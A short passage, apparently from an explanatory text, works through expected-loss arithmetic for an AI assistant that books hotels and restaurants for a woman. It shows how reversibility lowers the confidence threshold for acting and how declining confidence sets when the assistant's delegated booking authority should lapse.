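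L is lower when an action can be reversed. Suppose the woman can cancel a hotel booking at a cost of 5 and notices nine out of ten wrong bookings. The average loss from a mistake falls from 100 to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, and the threshold for acting falls from 0.99 to about 0.93. Most of the remaining loss comes from the bookings she doesn't notice, so the assistant should tell her what it has booked while she can still cancel.

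The same calculation can set the expiry date. If p for restaurants falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.7 over two years, it reaches the 0.8 threshold after one year. The assistant's authority to book restaurants should lapse then unless she renews it, or sooner if a major event makes the old records doubtful. Once it lapses, the assistant should ask before booking. If it can't reach her, it should make a booking she can cancel or wait until she is available.
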